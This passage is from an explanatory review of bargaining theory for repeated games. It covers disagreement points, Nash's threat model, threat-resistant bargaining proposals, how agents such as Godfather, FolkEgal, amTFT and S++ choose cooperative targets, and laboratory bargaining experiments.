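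The one-shot equilibrium is what self-interested players would do in a single round. Defecting is player 1's best action whatever player 2 does, and player 2 never does better by cooperating, so both defect and each gets 3. This realistically describes a relationship without trust. Its weakness is that many games have several one-shot equilibria. In the concert game with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), meeting at A is an equilibrium of each round. If that were the disagreement point, player 1 would already have their favourite outcome and there would be nothing left to negotiate.

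An advantage of using average payoffs from play so far as the fallback is that the agent has observed them. But suppose player 1 has always defected, while player 2 has tried cooperating in a quarter of the rounds. The averages are 3.75 and 2.75, and the target gives player 1 half a unit more per round than it would with the one-shot equilibrium as the fallback. The agent would be rewarding player 1 for exploiting player 2's attempts to cooperate.

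A bargaining model gives one way to choose the fallbacks. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) describe players who take turns making offers, with a small chance after each refusal that talks end for good. In equilibrium, each offer is just good enough for the other player to accept. In the original two-project game with a 10% chance of breakdown, player 1 would offer about (7.89, 3.55) and player 2 about (7.11, 3.95). The product of the payoffs is the same in both offers, about 28.05, and the offers converge on the Nash target of (7.5, 3.75) as the chance of breakdown shrinks. The fallbacks are the payoffs after talks end permanently, so an agent that accepts this model should ask what the players would do then.

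### Choosing threats before bargaining

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the players choose their own disagreement point. As Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, the model has two stages:

1. Each player independently chooses a threat, which is an action or a random mixture of actions. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
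2. The players receive the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point.

In the sabotage game, player 1 wants to maximize d₁ − d₂, and player 2 wants to minimize it. Sabotage makes this difference 2 whatever player 2 does. If player 2 threatens to defect, player 1 can't get more than 2, because defecting would make the difference 0 and cooperating would make it −4. The threats are therefore sabotage and defection, the disagreement point is (2, 0), and the agreement is (5, 3). Player 1 never carries out the sabotage, but having the option raises its agreed payoff to 5 per round, from the 4 it would get if the threats were mutual defection.

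The same reasoning works in other games. The agreement is always efficient, so any threat that improves one player's final payoff lowers the other's. The players therefore have opposite interests when they choose threats, even though they cooperate afterwards. Nash proved that this game of choosing threats always has an equilibrium, and that all its equilibria lead to the same payoffs.

A player may accept a worse fallback in order to lower the other player's. In the two-project game, when the Nash target lies between the corners, player 1 gets (15 + d₁ − 2d₂)/2. Player 1 would therefore give up to 2 units of their own fallback to lower player 2's by 1. The ratio is 2 to 1 because player 1 gains two units along the efficient edge for each unit player 2 gives up.

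The model works only if players must carry out their threats. Otherwise, if talks failed in a single play of the sabotage game, player 1 would defect and get 3 rather than sabotage and get 2. Nash recognised this problem, writing that carrying out a threat is generally not "something A would want to do, just of itself". According to Kuhn and colleagues, his theory relies on an umpire who enforces both contracts and commitments. Reinhard Selten later defined a stricter equilibrium that rules out threats a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

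If better threats lead to better deals, players also have a reason to spend resources on improving their threats. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties with a claim to the same land. Each first divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. The parties then divide the land peacefully under a rule they both know in advance. Their fallback is a fight, and the guns determine each party's chance of winning it.

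When the parties are identical, each gets half of the land under every rule, so all the guns are wasted. The egalitarian rule leads to the most guns, because a better fallback directly raises a party's share. Kalai–Smorodinsky leads to fewer. Under a third rule, equal sacrifice, both parties fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. This rule leads to the fewest guns and the highest payoffs. Anbarci and colleagues didn't analyse the Nash solution formally, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

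Equal sacrifice limits the arms race because a player's fallback affects the target only when it lowers the other player's ideal payoff. In the original two-project game, equal sacrifice selects about (11.67, 1.67). Player 1's side job leaves this target unchanged, but player 2's side job moves it to (9, 3) because it rules out some of player 1's best options.

The ranking is less reliable when the parties differ. In numerical examples, Anbarci and colleagues found that it held for moderate differences, but that with large ones no rule was always best for both sides. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds trade between the parties. If the gains from trade are large enough, either equal sacrifice or the egalitarian rule can support peace without arms, whereas the Nash solution always leads to some arming. An agent designer who wants to discourage threats therefore can't assume that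 the egalitarian rule is always the worst choice.

### Fallbacks that come from the repeated game

Nash's model has one round of threats and one agreement. In a repeated game, the players can threaten each other, suffer the consequences and keep bargaining.

Abreu and Pearce study players who do this and who can sign an enforceable contract at any time to set all later payoffs. If both players are known to be fully rational, almost any efficient division is possible. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that each player is a stubborn type who demands a fixed payoff and repeats the same action until the other gives in. A rational player can pretend to be one of these types, and each side waits for the other to concede.

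Let u₁ and u₂ be the players' demands, and let o₁ and o₂ be what each would get by accepting the other's demand. With an interest rate of r, player 1 concedes at the rate

λ₁ = r(o₂ − d₂)/(u₂ − o₂)

which is just high enough to keep player 2 willing to wait. Player 2's rate, λ₂, has the same form with the players swapped. Surprisingly, the player with the higher rate has the advantage. If player 1 would normally concede quickly but hasn't, player 2 soon becomes convinced that player 1 really is stubborn. When stubborn types are very rare, even a small advantage of this kind leads the other player to concede almost immediately.

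In the sabotage game, suppose player 1 demands 5 and sabotages while waiting, and player 2 demands 4 and defects. Then λ₁ is 3r and λ₂ is 2r, so player 2 is likely to concede at the start. If player 1 demands 5.5 instead and player 2 demands only 3, the rates are 5r and 6r, and player 1 is likely to concede. A player weakens their own position by demanding too much or by letting the other player wait in comfort. The strongest demands are 5 and 3, the same payoffs as in Nash's threat model.

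Abreu and Pearce prove that this holds generally. As stubborn types become rare, the players' payoffs approach those in Nash's threat model, provided that each side's possible types include one that makes the Nash demand and carries out the Nash threat. The result still holds when the other types can change their demands over time or respond to their opponent. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), they argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this setting than in Nash's. A player who sabotages while waiting has a reason to continue, since the other player may be about to give in.

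This is the best theoretical case for expecting threats to shape the target, but it depends on two strong assumptions. First, the players can sign binding contracts. Without them, neither player can guarantee the other a share of future payoffs, and many divisions become possible again. Second, stubborn types announce themselves truthfully. Wolitzky (2011) allowed types that players can't immediately tell apart, and showed that a suitable mix of them makes possible almost every efficient payoff pair above the security levels. An agent that doesn't know which stubborn types its partner considers possible therefore can't rely on the Nash threat payoffs as a prediction.

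In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013), players negotiate at the start of each round. If they fail to agree, they play some expected pair of actions for that round and negotiate again in the next. The fallback is therefore one bad round followed by a new agreement, and the players split the gain over this fallback in fixed proportions. One of the paper's axioms is that play after a disagreement shouldn't depend on how the talks failed, so a player can't be punished for making an unwelcome offer.

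An earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, applies the theory to a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can also pay each other. Suppose each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the partner gets −1. The players have equal bargaining power, and they weight the current round at 10% and all later rounds together at 90%. If disagreement meant permanent mutual defection, they would settle on 1 each. In Miller and Watson's equilibrium, player 1 can get as much as 1.5.

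1. If talks fail, player 1 defects for one round while player 2 cooperates, which pays (2, −1).
2. If player 2 goes along with this, the later rounds are worth about (1.39, 0.61). If player 2 defects instead, they are worth (1.5, 0.5), which is just enough of a penalty to deter it.
3. The fallback is the weighted average of the bad round and the later rounds, or (1.45, 0.45).
4. By agreeing to cooperate now, the players gain 0.1 in total. They split it equally, and player 2 pays player 1 enough to make the result (1.5, 0.5).

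The roles could also be reversed, so any division from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5) is possible at a given point in the relationship. Because the stage-game payoffs are symmetric and neither player has a better outside option, Player 1's advantage comes entirely from a shared expectation about who gives way when talks fail.

Miller and Watson find that the best play under agreement generally requires the players to do worse when they disagree than they could. If they cooperated equally well after a failed negotiation, they would have nothing to negotiate over. In *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (2023), they write that the standard approach to ongoing informal contracts gives bargaining power no effect, because the prediction depends on an arbitrary choice among equilibria. The practical lesson for a designer is to specify what the agent does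 in the rounds after a partner refuses its proposal, since those rounds are part of the fallback.

### Should a fair target reflect bargaining power?

Some bargaining power is hard to ignore, because Player 2 will not give up a side job that pays 2 for a target that pays less, however high the total. Power can also affect which norms last. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, considers a society whose members can sometimes impose an outcome that violates the norm, at a cost to themselves. Which norm is easiest to sustain depends on the technology available for imposing outcomes. It may be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, and it may still be unfair.

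Diffractor argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that a target based on threats rewards people for finding ways to hurt each other. The paper discusses a solution for players who can pay each other, which maximises their total payoff and divides it according to how well each would do in a contest to get further ahead of the other. If one player gains access to an action that they don't care about, but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, they can demand $500 for not using it.

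Diffractor traces the problem to the harmless-sounding axiom that having more actions available should never make a player worse off. Nash's threat model includes almost the same assumption, since a player can't benefit from giving up some of their strategies. Diffractor's counterexample is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel can't swerve, so a sensible opponent will. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that the driver take turns swerving. We may reasonably yield to someone who has no choice without also yielding to someone who chooses to be dangerous.

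Diffractor proposes using an equilibrium as the disagreement point, so that each player's fallback action is a best response to the other's. In the sabotage game, this gives a disagreement point of (3, 3) and a target of (4, 4). Using an equilibrium also removes the reward for inventing worse threats. If sabotage left player 2 with −2 instead of 0, the target would move from (5, 3) to (6, 2) under Nash's threat model but stay at (4, 4) under Diffractor's proposal.

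Diffractor admits that the proposal is incomplete. It allows correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate by following a shared signal and neither would gain by deviating alone. These are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but there are usually many, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one. One commenter on the essay objects that players would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining to improve the equilibrium. Another suggests using whatever happens when talks fail, but an agent that always reaches agreement would never find out what that is.

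It is harder to decide how to respond when a partner makes a threat anyway. Suppose 100 rounds of the sabotage game remain, and player 1 insists on (5, 3) while player 2 insists on (4, 4). Until one gives in, player 1 sabotages and gets 2 per round, and player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 does better by resisting only if player 1 gives in within 25 rounds, but player 1 does better by holding out as long as player 2 gives in within 33. So in a single relationship, refusing to reward the threat may lose a player more than it gains.

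The calculation changes for an agent that deals with many partners. If they know it will propose (4, 4) whether or not they can sabotage it, they gain nothing by acquiring the ability to sabotage it. The agent may have to accept some losses to make this believable. The policy will also fail against partners who don't know about it or are stubborn themselves.

To decide whether a target can reflect a fallback action, a useful test is whether the player would take that action even if it had no effect on the deal. Player 1 would take the side job that pays 3, because it's better than earning nothing, so the target can reflect it. The target can leave out sabotage, because it costs player 1 a unit per round compared with defection and is useful only as a threat.

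The payoffs alone don't settle whether a better side job should earn someone a larger share of what joint work produces. Under the Nash solution, player 1's job cuts player 2's payoff from 3.75 to 3, although player 2 contributes the same as before. That seems fair if player 1 earned the opportunity and is giving it up to take part, but less fair if player 1 was simply born richer, and the payoffs don't show which is true.

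The target still has to give each player more than their security level, whatever fallback an agent uses to divide the gains. In the sabotage game, (4, 4) meets this requirement because player 1 can guarantee only 3 and player 2 only 0.

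## Which solutions have working agents aimed for, and with what results?

Before a program can play, its designer must choose a target, a fallback and a response to refusal. Computer scientists have written such programs since about 2001. Most follow a plan that DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) sum up as "propose, then adapt" in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent proposes a target by playing its own part of it. If the partner doesn't respond as a copy of the agent would, the agent switches to learning what works against that partner.

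### Godfather: a threat without a rule

Littman and Stone designed Godfather with spectrum auctions in mind. US regulators treat explicit communication between bidders as collusion, but a bidder can still threaten a rival by driving up the price of the licences the rival wants. Godfather also negotiates only through its actions. It looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, and plays its half of the pair in the first round. After that, it plays its half whenever the partner played the other half in the previous round. Otherwise, it holds the partner to its security level for that round.

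Godfather doesn't specify a bargaining solution. It can target any pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels. In the two-project game, it reaches the egalitarian target because only one joint action qualifies. Both players choosing A gives (5, 5), whereas B gives player 2 no more than staying out. In the asymmetric concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), the security levels are about 1.33 and 0.67, so both meetings qualify and the designer has to choose between them. Littman and Stone's later equilibrium algorithm doesn't settle the choice either, because by the folk theorem every qualifying pair can be supported by an equilibrium.

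The gap caused no trouble in the 2001 experiments, because every game was symmetric and mutual cooperation gave each player 3. Those experiments are more useful for comparing Godfather with Bully, a selfish strategy that always repeats the action that earns it the most once its partner has learned the best response. In their game of chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3.5, the one who swerves gets 1.5, and each gets 1 if they crash. Against a learner that remembered its own last action, Godfather averaged 2.95 and Bully averaged 3.37. The learner's best response to Bully was to swerve every time, which gave it about 1.5, its security level.

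A selfish target can earn more than a fair one against a partner that only adapts. Bully loses this advantage against another Bully, because both go straight in every round and get 1 each, while two Godfathers would get 3 each.

When the target is already an equilibrium of a single round, threats can also be unnecessary, and an agent may do better by playing its part steadily than by enforcing the target. In another of the games, a player who defects alone gets 2 and the partner gets 0, while each gets 1 if both defect. Neither player gains by leaving mutual cooperation, so Bully cooperates every time. It averaged 2.85 against learners with and without memory. Godfather averaged 2.81 against the learner with memory but only 1.39 against the one without, which couldn't link the punishment to its own earlier move.

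### FolkEgal: searching for equal gains

Munoz de Cote and Littman built FolkEgal for games in which each round is a long sequence of moves, such as two robots crossing a grid. A payoff table would need a row for every complete plan, and there can be infinitely many. FolkEgal avoids the table by using a planning program that finds the joint plan with the largest weighted total of the players' payoffs, wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, for any weight w between 0 and 1.

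It begins with R, the best plan for player 1, and L, the best plan for player 2. If neither is the egalitarian solution, it searches between them for the point where both players' gains are equal.

1. It sets w so that L and R have the same weighted total, and asks the planner for the best plan under that weight.
2. If the new plan is better than L and R, it replaces whichever of them lies on the same side of the equal-gain line, and step 1 repeats.
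3. If no plan is better, L and R lie on the same edge of the feasible set. The players divide their rounds between the two plans so that their average gains are equal.

If even the best target offers one player almost no gain, the agent plays defensively instead of enforcing it.

In the concert game with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10), the search takes one pass. L is (7, 10), R is (10, 7) and the balancing weight is 1/2. No plan's payoffs total more than 17, so the players alternate.

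The search is fast because each pass at least halves the area in which a better plan could lie. If that area starts at 10,000 square units, 15 passes are enough to bring the smaller gain within one unit of its maximum.

Munoz de Cote and Littman chose the egalitarian solution because they consider it the fairest efficient outcome. They mention the Nash solution as another choice a designer could justify, but don't argue for either from axioms. Tossou and colleagues gave their learning algorithm, UCRG, the same egalitarian target.

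FolkEgal's tests used five grid games. Two players move at the same time, one square per step, and cannot pass through each other. A player who reaches a goal earns 100 points and ends the round, although both players can score by arriving together. A player loses 1 point for each step, or 10 in the asymmetric game, and loses nothing for standing still. The round also has a 5% chance of ending after every step.

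The table compares FolkEgal with three other methods. The defensive method assumes the partner will do as much harm as it can, and the optimistic method assumes the partner will help. The third, CE-VI, computes a correlated equilibrium at each step, in which the players follow a shared signal.

| Grid game | Defensive | Optimistic | CE-VI | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0, 0 | 45.7, 45.7 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
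| Chicken | 43.7, 43.7 | 42.7, 42.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.0, 46.0 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0, 0 | −20, −20 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0, 0 | −200, −200 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

In the coordination game, the players only have to pass each other without colliding, and both FolkEgal and CE-VI manage this perfectly.

In chicken, both players want the short route through the centre. Under CE-VI, one player always takes it and the other uses a side passage that is often blocked. Under FolkEgal, one player goes through the centre, steps around the goal and waits beside it until the other catches up. They then score together and swap roles in the next round. Compared with CE-VI, the player who always had the centre loses about 5 points and the other gains about 40.

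In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can reach a shared goal in two steps or a private goal in three. If both head for the shared goal, a coin flip decides who gets it. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected FolkEgal to send each player to its private goal. The algorithm instead found a slightly better solution, in which one player waits next to the shared goal and enters it only when the other reaches its private goal. The waiting player saves a step, and the players take turns in that role.

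In the compromise game, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. Two optimistic players keep colliding until the round ends. CE-VI's players get past each other, but they take longer than FolkEgal's. With FolkEgal, one player waits in the space between the goals while the other gets into position.

These results are good evidence for searching over whole plans and taking turns. They provide much less evidence about the egalitarian rule, because the first four games are symmetric, so the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide in them.

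The rules could give different results only in the asymmetric game. Player A can't reach its nearer goal unless player B gets out of the way. In one plan, both players walk to their goals on the left and arrive together, for payoffs of (32.13, 42.13). In the other, B steps to the right and A scores at the nearer goal, for payoffs of (85, −10), because the step lowers B's payoff and B never scores. FolkEgal uses the second plan in 2 of every 21 rounds and the first in the rest, so both players average about 37.2.

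The second plan has the larger total, 75 against 74.26, so an agent that maximised the sum would have B step aside in every round and lose 10 each time, although B could get 0 by standing still. If the agent considered only outcomes that give B at least 0, it would use the second plan in about 81% of rounds, for average payoffs of about (74.9, 0). This total is about half a point higher than under the egalitarian target, but B loses all of the payoff it would have received there.

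The Nash target in this game is about (37.4, 36.9), almost the same as the egalitarian one, because moving along the edge trades one player's payoff for the other's at nearly one to one. For the same reason, the utilitarian rule picks an extreme point for only a small increase in the total. The asymmetric game is therefore a reason to avoid maximising the sum, but not to prefer equal gains to the Nash solution.

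### Robots that bargain towards the Nash point

FolkEgal computes one target and relies on the partner to follow. Murray and Gordon's *Multi-Robot Negotiation* lets the agents talk first. It aims for a joint plan that is enforceable, efficient and fair, where fair means near the Nash solution.

One approach relied on the model of alternating offers, in which rational players settle close to the Nash solution. Agents that bargain in the same way should also end up near it, even if each cares only about its own payoff and none is programmed to value the product of their gains.

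The negotiation has two phases. In the first, the agents take turns revealing joint plans, and each checks that the other's plans are equilibria with credible punishments. An agent whose plan fails this check loses its turn. In the second phase, the agents take turns proposing one of the revealed plans or a random mixture of them. After each refusal, there is a small chance that talks end and both agents follow a disagreement plan they chose beforehand.

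Splitting the work this way gives each agent a reason to search for plans that favour it, but also to search for plans that are reasonably good for its partner, since the partner is more likely to accept those.

Murray and Gordon first tested the method on a two-wheeled robot. Each player controlled the speed of one wheel and had its own list of landmarks to visit. Either player could keep the robot from going anywhere by stopping its wheel, so "always stop" served as both the disagreement plan and the punishment. The game had about 25,000 states, and the most detailed planning took a few hours on a desktop computer.

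To save memory, the planner kept only the best outcomes under a limited number of weightings of the two players' payoffs. With two weightings, it found a different path to suit each player, and the agents agreed to choose between them at random with equal probability. With four or more, it found a path that served both players, and the agents agreed on that instead, using the same rule. Under Nash's independence axiom, leaving out options that the agents wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their agreement, but the planner with two weightings had left out the option they would have chosen.

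An agent can also exploit what its partner has overlooked. When Murray and Gordon restricted one player's computing, the other could get a better result for itself by revealing only some of the plans it knew about. Suppose player 1 in the two-project game reveals alternation and always B but hides always A. Alternation then has the largest product of payoffs among the revealed plans and their mixtures, so player 1 gets 10 per round instead of 7.5, and player 2 gets 2.5 instead of 3.75. Player 2 would notice the missing plan in such a small game, but could easily miss one in a game with 25,000 states.

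In the second test, a supply problem, two players drove trucks that delivered parts to an engine factory. The factory needed five parts in a particular order and didn't store any, and neither player could provide all five. The disagreement plan was for the players to sell their trucks and quit. The agents learned to coordinate, with one driving off to buy the fifth part while the other delivered the fourth. More detailed planning brought the agreement closer to the true Nash target.

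Murray and Gordon note that the plans would look similar to a human observer, even though their payoffs differ. In such a game, a partner can't easily infer the target by watching, so the agents' ability to talk matters as much as the rule they use.

### Agents that maximise the total

Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham started from the payoffs a good learning agent should achieve, whatever method it uses. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) gives the mature version of their criterion. In two-player games, the agent should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of partners, get at least close to its security level against anyone, and reach an efficient outcome when it plays a copy of itself.

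The demand for efficiency improved on their earlier criterion, which compared the agent's payoff with the worst efficient equilibrium of a single round. DiGiovanni and Zell point out that the earlier criterion is too weak for the prisoner's dilemma. The only one-shot equilibrium in that game is mutual defection, so two copies of the agent could meet the criterion by defecting forever. But efficiency still doesn't determine a target. In the two-project game, every mixture of A and B is efficient, from (5, 5) to (15, 0).

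The agents they built to satisfy these criteria chose their targets in different ways. Manipulator, from 2005, maximises its own payoff while giving the partner at least its security level. This resembles the dictatorial rule that satisfies many of the axioms, and the target depends on which player computes it. In the two-project game, Manipulator would aim for always B as player 1 and always A as player 2. If the partner doesn't go along, it switches to learning a best response, and if its payoffs drop too low, it plays defensively.

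The 2007 agent, PCM(S), maximises the sum of the cooperating players' payoffs, provided each gets at least its security level. Maximising the sum is a convenient way to ensure efficiency, because any change that helped one player and hurt nobody would raise the total. The agent first plays one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another, so that copies can recognise each other. It then tries to coordinate with them on a repeating sequence, and plays defensively if it finds that no other player is cooperating.

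PCM(S) would choose always B in the two-project game, since player 2's payoff of 0 equals its security level. In the sabotage game, every efficient outcome has a total of 8, so all the targets from (3, 5) to (6, 2) tie, as they all satisfy the security levels. PCM(S) resolves ties by having each player pick a sequence and occasionally switch to one that more players are using. A group can reach agreement this way, but the sequence it agrees on depends on which one happens to gain support first.

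Powers and colleagues also identify a weakness in guaranteeing a security level against every opponent. In chicken, a driver who knows that the other agent has this guarantee should always go straight, because the other agent will eventually swerve to protect itself. Two agents with the guarantee can't be in equilibrium, since either would do better by switching to a more aggressive program. A cooperative target is vulnerable if the partner can gain more by exploiting the agent's safety mechanism than by cooperating.

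In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich extended the sum-maximising approach to games played from screen images, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Before play, their agent, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), learns a cooperative pair of policies by rewarding both players for their combined payoff, and a selfish pair by rewarding each player for its own. During play, it follows the cooperative policy and uses simulations to estimate how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. When that gain passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to make the departure unprofitable, then returns to cooperating.

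In one of their games, a version of Pong, a player who scored gained 1 and the opponent lost 2. Selfish agents learned to score and both lost overall, whereas amTFT cooperated with a willing partner and stopped when the partner took advantage. The game is symmetric, so the outcome with the largest total payoff was also fair. In the two-project game, maximizing the total would lead amTFT to always choose B. Without a separate constraint, it would do so even if player 2 received less than their fallback payoff.

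Stastny and colleagues generalised the agent to amTFT(w), where w is any function that scores the players' joint payoffs. A designer can use the product of the gains or the smaller gain instead of the sum, and the learning and punishment work as before. Two amTFT(w) agents can fail to cooperate if their functions differ, even though both are willing to cooperate.

The generalisation shows that a designer can switch rules by changing one formula, while everything that makes cooperation stable stays the same. Ease of programming is therefore a poor reason for maximising the sum of payoffs.

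### S++: many targets and a falling aspiration

The agents described so far each commit to one target or one rule. S++, which Crandall introduced in 2014, considers many targets and chooses among them based on experience. Its targets are limited to repeating one joint action or alternating between two, because a partner is unlikely to recognise a longer pattern within tens of rounds. Each target must also give both players more than their security levels.

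For each target on this list, S++ has a strategy that plays its part without punishing the partner. If a partner that remembers only the last round could learn to accept the target, S++ also has a strategy that enforces it with punishments. In Crandall's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and a lone defector gets 1. S++ will alternate between mutual cooperation and defecting alone if the partner lets it, which averages 0.8 for S++ and 0.3 for the partner. It won't enforce this alternation, because a partner with such a short memory couldn't learn to accept it.

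S++ keeps an aspiration level and chooses only among strategies that could meet it. The level starts at the highest payoff that any of the agent's strategies could reasonably achieve. If actual payoffs fall short, the level drops by 1% of the gap each round, and strategies with lower potential payoffs become available. For example, if the level is 0.8 but the agent keeps getting 0.5, the level takes about 110 rounds to fall to 0.6.

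In the two-project game, the list has two efficient targets, playing A every round, which gives payoffs of (5, 5), and alternating between A and B, which gives (10, 2.5). Playing B every round is not on the list because it gives player 2 nothing above its security level. As before, the two targets tie under the Nash product, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky criterion favours alternation.

S++ doesn't need to break the tie. As player 1 it would start by seeking alternation, and as player 2 it would start with always A. If two copies met, the result would depend on whose aspiration fell first. S++ is therefore flexible, but its partner has no principle for judging an offer, and a partner that is slow to lower its demands may get the better deal.

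Crandall's enforcing strategies could also fail to enforce alternation in this game, because they retaliate only when the partner has benefited from deviating. Player 2 gets nothing from B whether it takes part or stays out, so by Crandall's formula it could skip every round of B without being punished. Player 1's average would then fall from 10 to 2.5, while player 2's would stay at 2.5. When a target requires the partner to take part in rounds that earn it nothing, the agent has to respond to deviations that hurt the agent, even if they don't help the partner.

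Crandall tested S++ in a tournament with seven other programs over 50 randomly generated games of 50,000 rounds. One was a version of Godfather that fills the gap in the original design. It considers the patterns of one or two joint actions that it can enforce, and targets the one with the largest product of gains. Over the first 100 rounds, this Godfather and a version of Manipulator that behaves identically at that stage had the highest average payoffs. S++ was close behind, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. By 1,000 rounds, S++ and EEE++, a related program with the same set of strategies, had overtaken the other six.

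So a fixed Nash target worked well from the start, and the ability to change targets helped later. But the margins in such tournaments tend to be small. Crandall notes that in an earlier comparison of 16 algorithms over random games, the best and worst average payoffs differed by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The gap between the designs grew when the programs had inaccurate estimates of their partners' payoffs. Crandall reran the tournament twice, adding random errors to these estimates with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.30. Godfather, Bully and both versions of Manipulator did significantly worse, while S++ and EEE++ were barely affected.

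In the two-project game, an error can mislead a program with a single target. If Godfather has player 2's payoff from B recorded as 1 instead of 0, it calculates a product of 30 for alternation, which breaks the tie with always A. Godfather would then insist on alternation, although player 2 would get 2.5 per round rather than the 3 it calculated. S++ can make the same mistake at first, but if player 2 resists, it will eventually try something else. Crandall credits this to S++ having many targets and continuing to compare them, whereas Manipulator tries one target and then gives up on it.

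Aspirations can also hurt an agent's early performance. Against Bully, the best available strategy often has a modest potential payoff, so the agent first tries strategies with higher potential payoffs and does poorly until its aspiration falls. Over the first 100 rounds against Bully, EEE++ did worse than the simpler program it was meant to improve. In interactions of only a few dozen rounds, a good first proposal matters more than the ability to revise it.

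### S#: proposing a target in words

S++ communicates only through its actions, and a person may not realise that it is proposing anything. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues therefore gave it a set of simple messages and called the result S#. S# can propose a joint action, suggest taking turns, warn of punishment and explain why it is changing course. It can also use its partner's messages when choosing its next strategy.

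Crandall and colleagues use the Nash solution to define mutual cooperation in their experiments, which lets them compare games that have no action labelled "cooperate". By that measure, pairs of a person and the algorithm S# cooperated about as often as pairs of people did, and exchanging messages increased cooperation considerably.

One of their games shows why the definition matters. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A set scores only if its blocks match in colour or shape, or if they all differ in both. The players can divide the blocks so that each scores 18 in every round. They can also let one player collect all the squares, which gives that player 40 and the other 10. If they take turns collecting the squares from round to round, each averages 25.

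An agent that looked for fairness within a single round would choose (18, 18). Alternating gives both players more and is the Nash target. It also beats the equal division under the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, since it raises both the smaller payoff and the total. However, it is hard to get a partner to accept 10 in the first round on the expectation of 40 in the next. S# can propose the alternation in words beforehand, whereas S++ would have to rely on the partner to recognise the pattern.

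## What do people agree on when they bargain with each other?

People who bargain over money in the laboratory tend to agree on equal payoffs, as long as equality doesn't cost either of them much. The egalitarian solution comes closest to this pattern of the four, but when players have different fallbacks, many pairs equalise their total payoffs instead of their gains over those fallbacks. What counts as an equal split also depends on what the players know about each other's payoffs.

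### Poker chips and the Nash axioms

Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's axioms directly in *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974). They paired up 60 male undergraduates and gave each pair one of three tasks. The first was to split a dollar. The second was the same, except that player 1 could take no more than 60 cents. In the third, the players divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to player 1 and 1 cent to player 2. Pairs who failed to agree earned nothing from the task.

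The table gives each rule's predicted payoffs in cents, with player 1's first, assuming that one cent is one unit of utility for both players.

| Task | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian | All ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split a dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | any full split | 50, 50 |
| Same, player 1 limited to 60 cents | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | any full split within the limit | 50, 50 |
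| Divide 60 chips | 40, 40 | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 120, 0 | 40, 40 |

In each task, all ten pairs reached the same agreement. The 60-cent limit made no difference, which supports independence and counts against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Scale invariance failed in the chip task. An invariant rule would have given each player 30 chips, but every pair gave 20 to player 1 and 40 to player 2.

Only the egalitarian solution matches all three results. The players gave up 40 cents per pair for equality: they settled for a total of 80 cents when they could have earned 120 by giving every chip to player 1. Nydegger and Owen didn't allow players to pay each other afterwards, and nobody suggested it.

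The experiment was small, the sums were small, and the partners sat face to face, which may have made it awkward to ask for more than half. When later experimenters put people at separate computer terminals, equal payoffs were still common but no longer universal.

### Why experimenters pay in lottery tickets

The chip result counts against Nash's theory only if money measures utility, and the theory doesn't assume that. Nydegger and Owen didn't measure their players' attitudes to risk, which can change the Nash solution. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem by having players bargain over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal prize.

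Suppose a player will win either $20 or nothing. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set the utility of nothing to 0 and the utility of $20 to 1. A 40% chance of winning then has an expected utility of 0.4, whether the player enjoys risk or avoids it. Risk attitudes would matter if the player could also get $10 for certain, because we would have to find out where the utility of $10 falls between 0 and 1. Players in the experiment never have that option, so the number of tickets a player holds measures their utility.

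The feasible set is therefore any two shares that add up to 100 tickets or fewer, whatever the prizes are. It is symmetric and both fallbacks are 0, so the Nash solution is 50 tickets each. Raising one player's prize from $5 to $20 changes only the unit of that player's utility, which doesn't affect the Nash solution. According to the theory, the players' knowledge of each other's prizes shouldn't matter either, because it isn't part of the feasible set or the disagreement point. The prediction assumes that players care only about their own winnings.

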